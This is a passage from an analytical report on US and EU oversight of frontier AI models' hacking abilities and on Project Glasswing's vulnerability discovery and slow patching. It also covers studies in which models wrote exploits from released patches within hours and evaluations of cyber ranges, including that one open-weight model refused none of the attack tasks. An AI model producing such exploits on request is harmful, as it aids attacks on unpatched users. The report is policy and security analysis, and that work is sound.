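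The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identifies another weakness: the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. The article proposes that federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money, assess the models first. It also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, publish criteria for trusted partners. Both changes would leave the final decision with the government, and publishing the criteria would cost very little.

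The framework also exempts models with published weights, at least for now, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). The exemption is strange, because release is the last chance to control such a model. Small models that are no use to attackers don't need it, since a capability threshold would already exclude them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials mostly left open-source developers out of the preview, so large companies know the rules and potential competitors don't.

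The arrangement may not be voluntary in practice. 高 quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who calls it soft compliance and thinks a company cannot refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. 高 also reports that five Democratic senators have asked the White House to explain its standards and the basis for the controls on Anthropic.

Labs have been cooperating. Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release in July. OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for voluntary review, which Altman called a "productive process", according to AInauten's *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra went first to a limited set of organizations on September 3 and was due to reach paying customers within days.

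Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical, therefore moved from its first customers to the public faster than the lower-rated Sol. This may be because the government finished its review before launch and OpenAI kept Astra's advanced cyber functions restricted. It could also mean that the review had become more lenient. The standard is secret, so nobody outside the process can tell which explanation is right.

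### The position in December 2026

Since then, the administration has added promises and a task force, but no binding rules for releases. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", promising stronger internal controls, independent audits and a board committee to review progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the commitment. Trump continued to oppose federal legislation, and Congress was at an impasse.

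On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The force adopted its charter on October 15 and gave itself 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to decide how the government should handle advanced AI, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It is planning a system for labs to warn the government early about break-ins, jailbreaks and similar problems, and it has asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks. Its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

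CAISI has had a larger role in practice than on paper. It tested Fable 5's safeguards and evaluated Sol, and its work helped both models reach the public. But the NSA decides which models the June order covers, and cabinet members took part in the decision on Sol.

The European Union has something closer to the statutory process Anthropic asked for. Under its AI Act, adopted in 2024, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They don't need permission to release a model. The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, under enforcement powers that the act scheduled to begin on August 2, 2026. A developer can read the rules in advance and challenge a decision in court. The law doesn't guarantee a good decision, because officials still have to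 judge whether a risk is serious enough to act on, as they did in Washington.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the labs and can't block a release. The American directive of June 12 covered any foreign national anywhere. As written, it included the British officials who had been helping to check Fable 5's safeguards.

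## Does the delay help defenders before others catch up?

Restricting access to a model protects people only if defenders use the extra time to repair their software, whether a lab or a government draws up the access list. In August, Anthropic described Project Glasswing as giving defenders "a window of time to find and fix vulnerabilities". The search for vulnerabilities went very well.

By May 22, 2026, about six weeks after the project began, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the two most serious grades. Anthropic reported that most partners had found hundreds each in their own software. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had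 found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. One release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

Outsiders can't check most of the 10,000, because the partners keep the details private until users have had time to update. Mozilla's number is more useful than the total because it counts repairs. But Firefox has paid maintainers and automatic updates, and much of the world's software has neither.

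### From finding a flaw to closing it

The best public record of what happens after a flaw is found is Anthropic's dashboard (2026), which covers only the open-source software that Anthropic scans itself. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that the record omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. The May counts of reports and fixes below come from an Openwall (2026) mailing-list message that quoted the dashboard at the time.

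| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by the maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Fix installed by users | Unknown | Unknown |

Most possible flaws never reach a maintainer, because people have to check them first. Outside security firms reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. By November they had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws and judged 94.2% of those to be real. Anthropic had confirmed more flaws than it could report. It also sent maintainers 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything.

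The next delay is with the maintainers, who had fixed about 12% of the reported flaws by November. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, got a much lower figure by counting entries in Anthropic's ledger, a public list that tracks each finding. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 marked as fixed. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), another 4,866 had been reported but not marked fixed, and Anthropic had yet to report 193 more.

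Both counts of fixed flaws, 217 and 629, come from Anthropic's records. KIberblick explains that the larger number includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, while VulnCheck counted only flaws labeled "fixed" in the ledger. The larger number is probably closer to the truth. That weakens VulnCheck's most damaging claim, that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes between September and November. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 202 fixes in the ledger in September and noted that the dashboard showed 421. By November, the dashboard's count had risen by 208.

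Many of the reports were also new. More than half of those in the November ledger had appeared there since early September, so a lot of maintainers had probably not yet had the usual 90 days. VulnCheck also misread a jump in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a bug that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. That is sloppy record-keeping, but it isn't rediscovery. (There has been some rediscovery. Garrity found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them.)

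Even on the more favorable count, seven of every eight reported flaws had no fix. Anthropic said in May that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably excludes bugs that are still unpatched.

Maintainers have good reasons to be slow. Several told Anthropic in May that they were short of people, and some asked it to send fewer reports. Reading a report takes hours, even when it turns out to be wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 that curl had published by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but of low severity, and nine were awaiting a decision. Curl is one unusually well-examined project, so its results may be worse than average. According to KIberblick, curl now accepts reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because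 of an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Attackers can therefore read about those flaws as soon as maintainers can.

Claude's severity ratings add to the work. Among the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Volunteers with little time can't use Claude's ratings to decide what to fix first when nearly every flaw is rated high or critical.

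Patching went faster where the people using the model owned the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. That is more than three times as many fixes as open-source maintainers had made in seven months of Mythos reports. The flaws may have been less serious, but Anthropic attributed the difference in speed largely to businesses fixing their own code. For much of the world's software, then, defenders needed faster patching more than a better model for finding flaws.

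### What a patch gives away

Releasing a fix also creates a risk. Attackers can compare the software before and after an update to work out which flaw it repairs, then attack computers that haven't installed it. This used to take skilled people weeks. The WannaCry ransomware struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 already-patched flaws took a month or more to exploit.

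In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how much faster Anthropic's models could write exploits for flaws that had already been patched. They took 21 flaws in the core of Windows from January and February 2026 and gave each model what an attacker would have had on the day the patch came out. Mythos Preview took 31 minutes to write its first program that crashed an unpatched machine using one of the flaws. It wrote such programs for 18 of the 21 flaws within six hours.

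The 31-minute result was a crash, which is only a step toward an exploit, though Axios described it as one. Full exploits, which gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine, took longer. Mythos Preview wrote eight of them in 18 hours, according to SecurityWeek, at an average cost of about $2,000. Opus 4.8 came close several times but never finished one.

These exploits work only for an attacker who already has an account on the machine, and a real attack also involves choosing targets and avoiding detection. But the comparison with ordinary update schedules is still alarming. Xiao and colleagues cite Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service for organizations, as an example of fairly quick patching. It typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of an organization's devices, and it forces a restart only on day 11. Firefox was no safer, because Mozilla publishes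 its source code and a fix is visible before the updated browser is ready. The median wait was 19 days for the flaws in a similar test. Mythos Preview wrote its first working exploit from one of those fixes in under an hour, although it did so on a stripped-down version without the full browser's defenses.

Project Glasswing produces far more patches than usual, and an attacker with a good enough model can use each one to find the flaw it fixes. This risk is manageable while only defenders have such a model. Once others catch up, a hospital whose scanners get updates twice a year may be in more danger from a flaw that the manufacturer has fixed than from one that nobody has noticed. Leaving flaws unpatched would be worse, since attackers would find many of them eventually. But a fix does little good until users install it, and Anthropic acknowledges that its dashboard doesn't measure installation.

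### How soon others caught up

OpenAI may never have been far behind. GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes both as among the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside tests suggested GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's version for vetted defenders, was as good as Mythos at finding bugs and writing exploits. The research group Epoch AI, however, put Mythos Preview well ahead of GPT-5.5 at writing exploits.

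By September, an OpenAI model had clearly outperformed Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated network for a model to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, broke into the range in every completed run with its cyber safeguards off, while Claude Mythos 5 never did. The range, called Zero Energy, has stronger security than the earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in.

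However, a rival's model doesn't help attackers much if the rival also restricts access to it. The release of a comparable model with published weights matters more, because its developer can't monitor it or take it back. AISI tracks how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by matching an open-weight model to the closest closed model and comparing their release dates. It uses 70 short tasks and several ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. In July, the best open-weight model AISI had tested, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

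Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, and for a few months no open-weight model could. Then in July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it finished the attack once in ten tries. But it trailed the strongest American models, reaching step 17 on average compared with their 28.5. On ExploitBench, a test built on flaws in Chrome, it never ran its own code, which the strongest models did for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

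Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came much closer. Moonshot released the model in October and its weights in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the two models did about equally well on three new ranges. On one range, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that a successful attack cost about $42 and that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks.

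Mythos 5 is slightly stronger than Mythos Preview, so on this evidence the head start over other developers' unrestricted models lasted at most about six months, or seven if we count from the release of the weights. That is close to the six months it took two students to copy GPT-2 in 2019.

The match may not be complete. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish three successes from two. The ranges also measure how well a model works its way through a network, whereas Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview largely because it could find unknown flaws in well-defended software and write exploits for them. Kimi K3 got all the way through a network once but couldn't fully exploit a single browser flaw, so the two skills don't always develop together. Kimi K3.1 Pro may still be behind Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software flaws.

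On June 2, Anthropic predicted that "many other AI companies" would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027). It also correctly warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI and Moonshot both reached that level before that period began, at least on these tests. Two companies aren't "many," so it is too early to judge the whole forecast, but it slightly overestimated how long defenders would keep their lead.

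A lab planning a restricted release now shouldn't count on more time than this. In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Open-weight developers have roughly kept pace, so the lead over them has stayed at several months while models' abilities have become more dangerous.

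### How long users are exposed

A lead of several months may not be enough. Suppose rivals catch up 8 months after a restricted release, and defenders take 3 months to find a flaw and another 6 to fix it and get the fix installed. The flaw is closed after 9 months, so users are exposed for 1 month.

Now suppose a better model lets defenders find the flaw in two weeks. They close it after six and a half months, six weeks before rivals catch up, which is how a restricted release is supposed to work. But if rivals catch up in 6 months, which is roughly what happened in 2026, users are exposed for two weeks. Even a defender who found the flaw on the first day would barely finish in time. If rivals catch up any sooner, a lab can't close the gap by improving the search, and somebody has to shorten the 6 months of fixing and installing.

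Defenders also find flaws gradually. In the original example, with rivals 8 months behind and repairs taking 6, only flaws found in the first 2 months are fixed before rivals catch up. Flaws found later leave users exposed from then until the repairs are done. Anthropic seems to have sent its largest batches of reports to maintainers in the autumn, when the lead was nearly over.

An exposed system won't necessarily be attacked, because an attacker with a new model still has to find the flaw, which could take months or never happen. But once a fix is public, the attacker may need only hours to find the flaw, and users who haven't installed the fix are still exposed. The period between the vendor releasing a fix and users installing it could therefore be the most dangerous.

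Anthropic drew a similar conclusion, and in June said it would gradually shift its support from finding vulnerabilities to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed. Many partners were already using Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before releasing it. Checking new code may prove more valuable than writing patches, because a flaw caught before release needs no patch and leaves attackers no old and patched versions to compare.

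### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

The rise in attacks is a poor measure of whether the delay helped defenders. The increase that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported began in September, before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a freely available model equal to Mythos 5 can't have started it. The agency pointed to cheap open models and resold access.

VulnCheck, however, found that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities and that this share has hardly changed, according to the technology site Clubic. If the share stayed the same, the number exploited roughly doubled, because more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. AI tools also find many minor flaws that criminals would ignore, which would lower the share even if attackers were getting better at exploiting the serious ones.

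VulnCheck also identified 442 entries in the public catalog as vulnerabilities that Anthropic had discovered, and found that attackers had exploited two of them, or 0.45%. It concluded that the danger had been overstated. At the general rate of 1.4% we would expect about six, so the difference is only four flaws. The project would also produce a low number if it were working, because it aimed to get these flaws fixed before attackers used them.

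These figures don't show what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Break-ins prevented by a patch leave no record, and a spy who uses an unknown flaw carefully may go undetected for years. 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* lists reasons why there might be no visible disaster: safeguards are working, most break-ins are still hidden, criminals are slow to adopt new tools, or Mythos really was far ahead of anything criminals had. We would learn more by following a sample of the flaws found through Glasswing, recording how many machines had the fix on the day Moonshot published its weights, and then checking which machines attackers got into. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

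### Was the danger exaggerated?

Some security experts think Anthropic exaggerated the danger of Mythos because the publicity was good for business. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity noticed that the April announcement came with little evidence and wondered whether it was an overhyped marketing campaign. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) rejected the common view that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The suspicion is reasonable because, according to Axios, companies and governments around the world were clamoring for access by May, which is more than most advertising could achieve for an AI company.

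Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* collects the technical objections. One concerns the limits of the Firefox test, which Anthropic itself had disclosed. In another, the head of Hugging Face reported that small, cheap open-weight models "recovered much of the same analysis" when given the vulnerabilities Anthropic had publicized.

The security company AISLE's result with cheap models proves less than people thought. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that AISLE asked the models to reason about how an exploit might work but didn't have them build one. In a later experiment, AISLE did rediscover a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD with cheap models, but it made no such claim about the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. AISLE acknowledged that writing working exploits might take a model like Mythos.

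AISI's independent tests also found a real improvement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model "a step up over previous frontier models", with the biggest gains on long simulated attacks. Ho (2026) compiled the public evidence for Epoch AI in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*. According to jc-aiwiki's summary, the jump in exploit-writing ability was large and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear whether the model was much better at finding flaws, because Glasswing's partners had also started spending far more on looking for them.

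Anthropic's claim about exploits seems to have held up much better than its claims about discovery. If a company spends ten times as much on searching and finds ten times as many bugs, the model may not be the reason. Some of Anthropic's discovery numbers were also inflated. By May, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its open-source findings as high or critical. People had checked 1,752 of them and confirmed the rating for 62.4%. Anthropic itself then estimated that the true total was nearly 3,900, which is still a lot of serious flaws.

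If the critics are right that cheap public models can find most of the same flaws given enough money and guidance, then Mythos was less special than Anthropic suggested, but software is in more danger, because anyone can pay to use those models. Restricting Mythos would also have delayed attackers less than Anthropic hoped. They would have had to wait for a model that writes exploits as reliably, but they could have started looking for flaws straight away.
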